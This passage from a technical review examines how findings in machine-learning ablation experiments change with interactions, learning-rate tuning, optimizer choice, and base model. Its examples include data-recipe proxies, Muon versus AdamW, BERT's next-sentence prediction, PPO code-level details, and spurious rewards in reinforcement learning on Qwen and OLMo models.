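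On 17 tasks for GEOS, a simulator of underground processes, the search tool lowered the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three effects were within about 0.011 of zero. Ho and colleagues did not report interactions, but their published averages give estimates of −0.010, +0.007 and +0.002 for the three aliased pairs, with a standard error of about 0.009, so none differs clearly from zero. They also ran one configuration from the missing half, with everything on except the search tool. The main effects alone predict a score of 0.923, and the actual score was 0.911, which is within the noise.

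The effects of the additions depended more on the simulator than on one another. In a single run of the same design on OpenFOAM, which simulates fluids, the compulsory check raised the average score by 0.168 and the other three additions changed it by less than 0.01. On GEOS, the check had made almost no difference to the average. The scoring rules differ between the two simulators, so only the pattern of effects is comparable.

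For a third simulator, LAMMPS, Ho and colleagues credit the cheat sheet with a gain of 2.13 points out of 10 when the agent used a DeepSeek model. But they tested only six configurations, and all except the bare agent combined the cheat sheet with at least one other addition. The 2.13 points are the average gain from these combinations, so the cheat sheet's own contribution is unknown.

In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, Chong (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that answers questions from documents. One feature, a completeness check, looks for missing parts of an answer and retrieves more text to fill them. The other three respectively use the table of contents to find relevant sections, split the question into smaller searches, and add neighbouring passages. The design called for 768 runs, covering each combination with 24 questions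 and two language models. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

The four features gained 0.71, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.02 points when each was added alone to the baseline. These gains sum to 1.22, but all four features together gained only 0.75. The clearest overlap was between the completeness check and the table of contents, which added 0.30 points without the check and about 0.06 with it. Chong calls this suggestive, because it was the only one of 11 interactions whose confidence interval excluded zero. If the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one such result 43% of the time. The estimated interaction also shrank by almost half when two other language models scored the answers.

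### How often interactions changed a decision

Dividing the largest two-factor contrast by the largest main effect puts experiments with different units on a common scale. This ratio would be 100% for two fully redundant parts. Most of these values come from the published averages rather than the papers' own analyses. The last row compares only Polar and NoPE.

| Experiment | Largest main effect | Largest two-factor contrast | Ratio |
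|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, OpenFOAM | 0.168 | 0.017 | 10% |
| Sengupta | 0.098 nats | 0.012 nats | 12% |
| Ho and colleagues, GEOS | 0.037 | 0.010 | 28% |
| Chong | 0.39 points | 0.12 points | 31% |
| Ousherovitch and Wang | 0.0030 bits per byte | 0.0023 bits per byte | 76% |
| Akbar, retrieval | 26 points | 22 points | 82% |

In the last two experiments, a developer who tested one change at a time would have rejected a higher learning-rate floor or Polar Attention, though each helped in the right combination. In Sengupta's experiment, the developer would have kept a gate that had no benefit on average. The overlap in Chong's experiment makes the table of contents less useful but gives little reason to drop it, since the table requires no extra calls to a language model. No interaction in the agent experiments is clear enough to change a developer's choice.

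Six experiments cannot establish a general rate, partly because researchers may choose a factorial design when they already suspect an interaction, as Ousherovitch and Wang did. Whether an interaction changes a conclusion also depends on the size of the main effect. Sengupta's interactions were too small to erase the gain from experts, but large enough to reverse the effect of the gate and change the relative ranking of normalization and the hybrid.

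Some reported interactions also disappear on closer inspection. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), which tested all eight combinations of three mechanisms, withdrew an interaction statistic reported in earlier versions because the data from individual runs were unavailable. The remaining results did not support a claim of synergy. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, mismatched starting values produced most of an apparent interaction. Sengupta found a faulty GPU routine that leaked the next token to the model, but only at one layer width. A fault that affects only some configurations can create a false interaction, which will reappear when the runs are repeated with new seeds.

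## Findings that changed with the learning rate or the tuning

Experimenters usually keep hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training such as the learning rate and batch size, the same in every run of an ablation. Two runs then differ in only one respect, but the comparison can still favour one of them, because a learning rate that suits one optimizer or data set may be too high or too low for another. In that case, the learning rate interacts with the change being tested, and the experiment measures the effect of that change at only one learning rate.

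### One setting or each side's best setting

Write L(t, η) for the average final loss of version t at learning rate η. Comparing versions A and B at one fixed rate η₀ measures

L(B, η₀) − L(A, η₀)

Tuning each version separately, and then comparing their best results, measures

min L(B, η) − min L(A, η)

where each minimum covers all the learning rates tried. Suppose that A reaches its lowest loss, 3.00, at a rate of 0.001, and B reaches 2.98 at 0.004. For both, the loss rises by 0.02 at half or double the best rate, and by 0.08 at a quarter or four times the best rate.

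| Learning rate | Loss of A | Loss of B | Effect of switching to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.00 | 3.06 | +0.06 |
| 0.002 | 3.02 | 3.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.004 | 3.08 | 2.98 | −0.10 |
| Each at its best | 3.00 | 2.98 | −0.02 |

A researcher who tests both A and B at A's best learning rate will conclude that B does harm, and one who tests both at B's best rate will overstate B's benefit fivefold. With curves of this shape, the difference between A and B is linear in the logarithm of the learning rate, so it changes sign at some rate unless the two best rates coincide. Here it changes sign just below 0.0017.

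The fixed comparison is the right one for a developer who will make the change without retuning, while one who will tune the final model needs the comparison of best results. A factorial design with the learning rate as a factor shows the interaction, but the main effect of B depends on which rates are included. With 0.001 and 0.002, it would be +0.02, which again favours A.

### Large batches and generalization

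An early dispute of this kind concerned batch size, the number of examples in each training step. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) investigated why networks trained with large batches did worse on new data than those trained with the usual 32 to 512 examples. They presented evidence that large batches lead to sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply. Small batches give noisier estimates of the gradient (the direction of steepest increase in the loss), and this noise helps the network escape sharp minima.

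A larger batch also means fewer updates for the same amount of data. One pass over the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet takes about 5,000 updates with batches of 256, but about 156 with batches of 8,192. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the gap to the small number of updates, although it notes that the gap had seemed to remain even when researchers trained until the loss stopped improving.

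*Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, a 2021 survey, reports that adapting the number of updates could completely close the generalization gap between large and small batches. It also describes ImageNet experiments that raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a gradual warm-up, and lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192. In 2019 Christopher Shallue and colleagues at Google tuned the hyperparameters separately for each batch size. They found no evidence that larger batches generalize worse, and attributed most of the disagreement in the literature to differences in tuning and compute budgets. The supposed harm of large batches therefore nearly disappeared, though large batches did not prove generally better. A large batch can still give a worse model if the developer keeps the old learning rate or allows too few updates.

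### Ranking data recipes with small models

A data recipe is a set of choices about the training text, such as which sources to mix and how strictly to remove duplicates. Developers often compare recipes by training a small proxy model on each, using the same hyperparameters every time. Another team then trains the large model on the winning recipe and tunes the hyperparameters for it. The proxy experiment finds the best recipe for one hyperparameter setting, but the developer needs the recipe that will be best after tuning.

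*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on 23 data recipes. Ten were mixtures based on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, and three were established web corpora. The rest varied the strength of a quality filter or of deduplication. The proxy models had 70 million to 125 million parameters, and the main target models had 774 million and 1 billion. For each recipe, the researchers tuned the target's learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

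A slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two data recipes: DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and a version of DCLM that removes more documents with repeated phrases. Researchers trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each, with three seeds, at two similar rates that practitioners might choose. DCLM gave a lower validation loss and a higher average score on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the more strictly deduplicated version did better on both measures at the higher rate.

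A similar error occurred with a larger model, which had a billion parameters. At a learning rate of 0.003, it did best when trained on a mixture with 70% of its text from the better-scoring part of a web corpus. After tuning, its loss with that mixture was more than 0.05 higher than with a 50:50 mixture.

Wang and colleagues compared the proxies' rankings of all the recipes with those of the tuned 774-million-parameter model, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.75 when the proxies used standard learning rates, and above 0.92 for all three families of proxy when they used small learning rates. A team that kept only the top few recipes from the proxies with standard learning rates could end up with a final model whose loss was more than 0.25 higher than with the best recipe. That gap is dozens of times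 the seed noise in the pretraining studies described earlier.

To explain the reversals, the researchers considered a single training step. The step moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the training data. The resulting change in the validation loss is approximately

Δℓ_val ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

with a = ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ and b = ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ. The first-order term, a, measures how well the training gradient lines up with the validation gradient. The second-order term, b, measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Suppose recipe i has both a larger a and a larger b than recipe j. Then i lowers the validation loss more only if

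η < 2(a_i − a_j) / (b_i − b_j)

Above this threshold the order reverses. Noise in the gradient adds to the second-order term, especially with small batches.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, typically 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, so that the first-order term dominates. They also measured gradient alignment directly over the first 2,000 steps of proxy training. Even at higher learning rates, this measure correlated at about 0.88 with the tuned target's ranking, while the correlation for the proxy's own loss fell below 0.4. This supports their explanation, although the calculation applies to plain gradient descent and the experiments used AdamW.

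The evidence for the remedy has several limits:

- The supporting proof covers wide two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns.
- The experiments stop at a billion parameters and use each training example once, so they do not cover repeated data or a planned order of examples.
- At a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. A different validation set could change it.
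- The method estimates which recipe will be best after tuning, but not by how much or at what learning rate.
- Rounding can erase updates smaller than about 10⁻⁷, so the rate cannot be arbitrarily small.

The remedy avoids the interaction between data and learning rate but doesn't measure it. Wang and colleagues consider the remedy a temporary fix and argue that developers should eventually optimize data and learning rate together.

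### Variants of a fine-tuning method

LoRA adapts a trained language model to a new task by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested ordinary LoRA and variants of it on a set of school mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, LoRA-GA, one of many proposed variants, scored 64.1% and ordinary LoRA scored 52.8%. At 10⁻⁴, the best variant scored 75.59% and ordinary LoRA scored 75.51%.

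The lead of more than 11 points shrank to 0.08. LoRA-GA starts with gradients about 100 times larger, which helps when the learning rate is too low for ordinary LoRA. A higher learning rate gives ordinary LoRA much the same benefit. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods with thorough tuning and similarly found that some variants had small advantages in particular settings, but ordinary LoRA often matched or beat them.

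### Claimed speed-ups over AdamW

Inventors of new optimizers often claim that their method trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026, first released in September 2025) tested such claims on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that many of the baselines were poorly tuned. Several earlier papers had used a recipe from GPT-3 with a learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimizer no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore seem twice as fast as the AdamW baseline.

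Giving every optimizer the same hyperparameters does not make a comparison fair, because their best values differ. Lion, which uses only the sign of each update, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Another optimizer, Kron, needed about 0.5 to beat AdamW at all. The data loader can also change the best values. The code behind Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speed-up, did not fully shuffle the training text, which lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With full shuffling and separate tuning, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

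They tuned each optimizer by varying one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeating until nothing improved. Like any one-at-a-time search, this can miss a better setting that requires changing two hyperparameters together. To compare an optimizer's speed with AdamW's, they fitted AdamW's loss as a function of training tokens. They then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match that optimizer's loss, and divided by the number the optimizer had used.

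No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, treat each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW scales the update of each parameter separately. Their speed-up fell from about 1.4 times in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. Better tuning and larger models reduced the advantage, but the best optimizers were still faster than AdamW.

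Rankings among the new optimizers did reverse. Muon was the best at one to four times the standard amount of training text (about 20 tokens per parameter), but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Another benchmark had placed Mars, a refinement of AdamW, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues found the opposite and suspect that batch size explains most of the disagreement, since the other group tuned mostly with much smaller batches.

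Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline in speed-up over AdamW with model size, which they argue may come from badly chosen hyperparameters for larger models, where thorough tuning takes too much compute. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate to a model's width and depth, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the speed-up quickly vanished without proper scaling.

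Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. Wen and colleagues set the hyperparameters of their largest models by extrapolating from smaller ones. They checked this with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. An equivalent search for Muon would help show whether its advantage really declines or its settings were further from the best.

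Their fitted curves also predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active per token) and 72 billion parameters (8 billion active). Larger batches further improved Muon's results but not AdamW's. These models differ too much from those in the extrapolation to test the prediction directly, but the results show that Muon's advantage does not generally reverse at larger scale.

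### Muon under a time limit

Muon did worse than AdamW in an automated research campaign, contrary to these results. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models plan, run and analyse experiments. One task was to train the best possible language model with fewer than 100 million parameters in 20 minutes on a single GPU. In the campaign run by Claude Opus 4.6, Muon lost all six direct comparisons, by 5% to 12%, whereas in Sengupta's factorial it lowered the loss by 0.051 nats on average.

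The time limit probably explains much of the reversal. Muon does extra matrix calculations at each step, so it may process less text in 20 minutes. In the Opus campaign, the basic version of a 16-layer model processed 141,000 tokens per second, while versions with Muon processed 50,000 to 114,000. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers by the number of tokens, because a good implementation can keep the extra time per step below 10%.

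*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW with equal amounts of data and with equal training time, using language models of 18 million and 34 million parameters and five matched seeds. With equal data, validation loss averaged over the whole of training was 3.3% lower with Muon for the smaller model and 4.5% lower for the larger. With equal training time, it was 7.0% and 3.4% lower with AdamW. Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time in this implementation, which was not optimized for speed. The reversal applies to small models with this implementation and may disappear with faster code.

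Tuning may also have put Muon at a disadvantage. Akhtar and colleagues had 23 candidate settings for each optimizer. Trying one at random would, on average, give a result 13.7% above the best available with Muon and 7.5% above it with AdamW. After five random trials, the gaps were 1.7% and 0.4%. Giving both optimizers the same small number of trials favours AdamW, at least with these candidates.

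The ALPHALAB result is also noisy. Competition for the GPUs alone could change a score by about 0.05 bits per byte, as much as some of the gaps between the optimizers. In another campaign, run by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the four best models used Muon for some parameters and AdamW for the rest. The Opus system recorded in its notes that Muon was "Always 5–12% worse than AdamW", but the evidence supports that rule only for the code and time limit of the Opus campaign.

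A sensitivity check can show whether incomplete tuning threatens a conclusion. In Muon training, AdamW still updates some of the parameters, with a separate learning rate. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) took this rate from its tuned AdamW runs, then tested several alternatives on 60-million-parameter models. The loss varied by at most 0.021 nats, while Muon's lead over AdamW in pretraining was 0.03 to 0.20 nats, so further tuning of that rate could not have changed which optimizer won.

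### Data selection with different optimizers

The value of selecting training data can also depend on the optimizer. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, tested a method that reads twice as many examples as it needs at every step and trains on the more useful half. It scores each example by how much the resulting update should lower the loss on a set of benchmark questions. Because the optimizer determines the update, each optimizer has its own scoring rule. The table shows how much selection lowered the loss on such questions, after the same number of training steps:

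| Optimizer | Gain at 124 million parameters | Gain at 720 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| D-Muon, a version of Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

In the smaller model, selection helped considerably with AdamW and hurt slightly with D-Muon. Each configuration had only one seed, so the two negative values are weak evidence of a sign reversal. The gain from selection was 0.134 larger with AdamW than with D-Muon, which is much stronger evidence that the size of the gain depends on the optimizer. In the larger model this difference shrank to 0.055, but it still affected the choice of optimizer. Without selection, D-Muon and AdamW were almost level, at 2.993 and 2.995. With selection, AdamW led by 0.053.

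According to the theory behind the method, the gain from selection is proportional to the spread of the scores. If an optimizer gives nearly every example the same score, choosing the top half is little better than choosing at random. This can happen with Lion, because the sign of an update depends mostly on the running average of past gradients and hardly on the new example.

Changing the optimizer in this experiment also changes the scoring rule, so the table shows only their combined effect. Fan and colleagues therefore trained with D-Muon while scoring the examples by AdamW's rule. This worked clearly better than scoring by D-Muon's own rule, which suggests that much of D-Muon's disadvantage comes from how it scores examples rather than how it trains on them.

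As with Muon, whether selection helps or hurts also depends on the budget. Selection has to process every example it reads, including the half it discards. When Fan and colleagues counted all the tokens read, selection did worse than ordinary training for each of the five optimizers.

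## Findings that depended on another component or on the base model

Developers can retune the learning rate before comparing two recipes, but they have more trouble noticing that a result depends on the format of the training text or on the pretrained model that every experiment started from. In each case below, later researchers changed a factor like these and reached a different conclusion.

### Next-sentence prediction and paired inputs

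BERT, a transformer from Google, was trained on two tasks at once. The first was to fill in words hidden from it. The second, next-sentence prediction, was to tell whether two passages were consecutive or came from different documents. Jacob Devlin and colleagues tested the second task by training a version without it, using the same data and hyperparameters. They reported in *BERT* (2018) that removing it significantly hurt performance on three tests of language understanding. The largest drop was on QNLI, a set of questions about short passages, where accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9%.

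Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated the comparison with five seeds per version and found no such benefit. These are their median scores:

| Input | Next-sentence prediction | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of passages | Yes | 78.7 | 84.0 | 64.2 |
| Continuous text, crossing documents | No | 79.1 | 84.7 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text from one document | No | 79.7 | 84.7 | 65.6 |

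They suggested that the original ablation might have removed next-sentence prediction but kept the paired inputs. If so, the two groups ran different comparisons, and both results can be correct. The task may help a model that reads pairs, while a model that reads continuous text does better still. As in the DAGLoop example, the fourth combination cannot exist, because next-sentence prediction on continuous text would have no pairs to work with.

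*SpanBERT* (2019) found that training on continuous text without next-sentence prediction was almost always better than training on pairs of passages with it. According to the paper, pairs can do harm because each passage gets only part of the input length, and because an unrelated second passage adds noise when the model fills in hidden words.

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020), in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, tested the configuration missing from RoBERTa, with split inputs but no next-sentence prediction. They concluded that next-sentence prediction is harmful because it splits the context and teaches little about meaning. On the GLUE language tests, a model trained only to fill in words averaged 78.8, and one that also learned next-sentence prediction averaged 77.5. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.27, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. But their inputs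 were only 128 tokens long, compared with 512 in RoBERTa, and splitting may do more harm when inputs are shorter.

When the researchers instead asked the model whether two adjacent passages were in the right order, the average was 79.1, about the same as with no sentence task. A harder task can apparently make up for the handicap of splitting the input into two passages.

### Replay capacity and n-step returns

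Many game-playing agents learn to predict the total future reward of each action. They store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Shangtong Zhang and Richard Sutton reported in 2017 that a large buffer can significantly hurt performance. Their agents used one-step returns, in which the training target is the next reward plus the agent's estimate of all later rewards. An n-step return instead adds the next n actual rewards to an estimate of the rewards after them.

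In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), William Fedus and colleagues enlarged the replay buffer of two Atari-playing agents from one million to ten million steps of experience. The scores of DQN, the basic agent, hardly changed, while those of Rainbow, which adds several refinements to DQN, rose by about 29%.

To find out which refinement mattered, the researchers added each one to DQN and removed each one from Rainbow, with both buffer sizes. DQN benefited from the larger buffer only when it had n-step returns, and removing n-step returns was the only change that stopped Rainbow from benefiting. The add-one-in and leave-one-out results agreed because the researchers varied the buffer size in both. An ordinary ablation table, with the buffer fixed at one million steps, would not have shown the interaction between n-step returns and buffer size.

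The reason for this result is less clear. An n-step return includes rewards that followed from the agent's older, worse decisions. A larger buffer holds more of these decisions, so in theory it should hurt performance. Fedus and colleagues suspected that n-step returns are noisier and that a larger buffer offsets the noise. When they made the games less random, the benefit of a larger buffer shrank but did not disappear, so noise is at most part of the explanation.

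### Code-level choices in PPO

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) both limit how far one update can change an agent's behaviour. TRPO limits a measure of the distance between the old and new behaviour, while PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action. When John Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in 2017, it outperformed TRPO on simulated robots, and the clipping seemed to be the reason.

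The standard PPO code also contained several small additions, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Logan Engstrom and colleagues separated these from the algorithm in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). They tested both algorithms with and without the additions, which makes a two-by-two factorial for each robot:

| Robot | TRPO, plain | PPO, plain | TRPO with additions | PPO with additions |
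|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

Most of PPO's reputed advantage over TRPO came from code-level additions. The usual comparison is between PPO with these additions and TRPO without them, and PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Switching from TRPO to PPO without the additions changes the scores by −56, +99 and +88, respectively. Adding them to TRPO raises its scores by 259, 423 and 444.

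The factorial also shows the ranking of PPO and TRPO reversing on Humanoid, where PPO scores 88 points higher than TRPO without the additions but 224 points lower with them. The additions therefore help TRPO more on Humanoid, but on Walker2d they help PPO more, raising its score by 557 points and TRPO's by 259. Even a complete factorial on one robot would not have shown which algorithm benefits more in general.

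### Random rewards for mathematical reasoning

Khatri and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. A common method called GRPO takes a group of answers to the same problem, each with a reward r_i of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and calculates an advantage for each answer i:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

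Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In 2025 several groups reported that such training also works with very little correct feedback, for example from a single solved problem or from the model's own majority vote. Most of them used Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how bad the rewards could be before training stopped helping. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and kept the other settings fixed. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

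| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The results on Qwen alone suggest that correct rewards hardly matter. The researchers then repeated the training on other models, including Llama 3 from Meta and OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. Spurious rewards almost never helped these models, and some got worse. Two of the published methods that need little feedback also produced strong gains on Qwen and often none elsewhere. The effect of reward quality therefore depends on the base model, which most studies had held fixed. Researchers have continued to rely on Qwen. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that 44 of the 46 studies they reviewed, all of which train a model with such rewards,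 used a Qwen model.

The results also depend on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen's training data cutoff, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Part of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that a meaningless prompt raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. This is almost as much as random rewards add, and it requires no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without that training.

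### Clipping, contamination and model strength

A coin toss carries no information about correctness, and the average advantage is zero. Three main explanations compete for why the model improves anyway.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO. Once a token's probability has moved by more than 20%, clipping stops any update that would move it further in the same direction. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, they are 0.68 and 1.02, and no probability can reach 1.02. Clipping can therefore block decreases in this token's probability but not increases, so random updates tend to raise it, and the model does more of what it already did often.

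In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to more than 90%.

An experiment without any training supports this account. The researchers made each model begin its answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. Accuracy rose by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell by 21.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, using code doesn't fully explain Qwen's gains from training. When the researchers rewarded particular wrong answers only if they contained no Python, Qwen gained as much on MATH-500 as before.

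*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model did so for any problem. The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse.

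The audit is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen. The arithmetic experiment is less decisive because it changes the task as well as removing the contamination. Qwen may not have learned a good way to do long calculations with decimal answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both explanations and propose model strength instead. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in their work, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Shao and colleagues had found no consistent gain without clipping, although performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

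Chen and colleagues argue that a strong model writes few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct ones by an average of

n(G − n) / G

compared with accurate rewards. For a group of 16, this is 4 with eight correct answers and 1.75 with fourteen. The formula helps explain why training disturbs strong models less. It does not explain why they improve, because n(G − n)/G is also the entire advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers. On average, random rewards leave none of it. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with only two correct answers has the same expected loss as one with fourteen.

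Their experiments offer more direct support. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned from a stronger reasoning model improved with random rewards about as much as Qwen did, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. But the original Llama and the stronger model both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorization could still explain this result.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network by inserting layer outputs from a Qwen model trained with spurious rewards into the original model, a method called activation patching. This restored many of the correct answers gained in training, though the effect dropped sharply after layers 18 to 20. The same patching restored almost none in Llama. During training, Qwen also became more certain of the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole, which suggests it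 was recalling answers rather than reasoning better.

Yan and colleagues selected the questions that Qwen got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked. This procedure can locate the source of the new answers, but it assumes that those answers are memorized. On a benchmark with no sign of leakage, Yan and colleagues still saw small gains, and the same questions improved whatever the reward. They think better formatting may be the cause.

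### Two OLMo-2 checkpoints trained on identical answers

If model strength works only through the quality of the answers, two models that train on the same answers should gain equally. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of pretraining, and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen text. Each checkpoint wrote answers to arithmetic word problems. The researchers gave the answers random rewards and trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs per combination. They generated the problems themselves, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

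| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The two factors are the source of the answers and the model that learns from them. When both checkpoints learned from the later checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained 10.8 points more than the earlier one. When both learned from the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained 3.9 points more. The interaction is the difference between these gaps, 6.9 points, so both factors matter.

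The runs behind these averages varied widely. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, and the other 15 gained about 0.4 on average. The evidence that the learner matters therefore comes mainly from the later checkpoint's answers, where the mean gain does not depend on one run.

The result contradicts any explanation based only on answer quality. It is compatible with a broader version of the model-strength explanation, because the later checkpoint was also more accurate from the start. It does not establish how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from memorization.

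In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues trained each checkpoint on new answers it generated itself. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards added 4.3. At a slightly later checkpoint, in mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, because four of the eight runs reached 59% or more. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. A researcher who tested only one checkpoint of OLMo-2 could therefore have concluded that random rewards hurt performance, had little effect, or helped substantially.

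The prompt also matters. The researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, a mid-training checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The training may therefore strengthen a way of answering that the model already has and that the instruction triggers.

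Gupta and Joshi still consider the cause of the gains an open question, because the competing studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. More than one explanation could also be true. Clipping could strengthen a habit in one model, and that habit could be recalling a leaked answer in one task and using a better format in another.

### Matching the task to the model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, proposed that what matters is how well the model already handles the task. They measured this by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

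pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model can have a high pass@k and still answer poorly on a single attempt.

They trained a Qwen and a Llama model with several rewards and tested both on mathematics and logic. The Operation puzzles, which define new mathematical symbols, distinguish their explanation from contamination because both models have a high pass@k on these puzzles but neither could complete a truncated one from memory.

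| Task | Model | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Operation | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Operation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
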